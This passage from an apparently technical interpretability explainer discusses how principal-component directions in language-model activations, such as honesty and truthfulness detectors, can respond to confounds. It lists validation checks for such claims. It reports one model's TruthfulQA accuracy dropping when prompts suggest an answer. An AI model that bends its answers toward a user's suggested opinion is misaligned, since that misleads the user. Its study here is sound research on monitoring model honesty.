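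This method is weakest on specificity, because prompts that differ in only one respect can't show whether the direction also responds to something else. Zou and colleagues' honesty detector reacted when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying, and their immorality detector reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Their truthfulness direction was also sensitive to a user's opinion. When the prompt suggested an answer, the 13B model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 49.7% to 37.8%. Reading the activation at the middle token of "truthfulness", rather than the prompt's last token, avoided the drop.

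A claim that PC1 represents a concept should therefore come with several checks:

- **Held-out data.** The scores should predict the concept on new prompts with different wording, and on ordinary text that includes moderate scores as well as the extremes.
- **A planted distraction.** Adding an irrelevant word or opinion to a random half of the prompts, and then running PCA again, shows how easily something else can take over PC1.
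- **Interventions.** Changing the score should change the concept in the output and leave other things alone. A fair control moves the activation equally far in another direction.
- **Resampling.** Running PCA on random halves of the prompts shows how far PC1 turns. Prompts that share a topic or a template should stay in the same half.
- **A comparison with the difference of means.** If the two directions are far apart, the analyst should find out what else varies in the prompts before giving PC1 a name.
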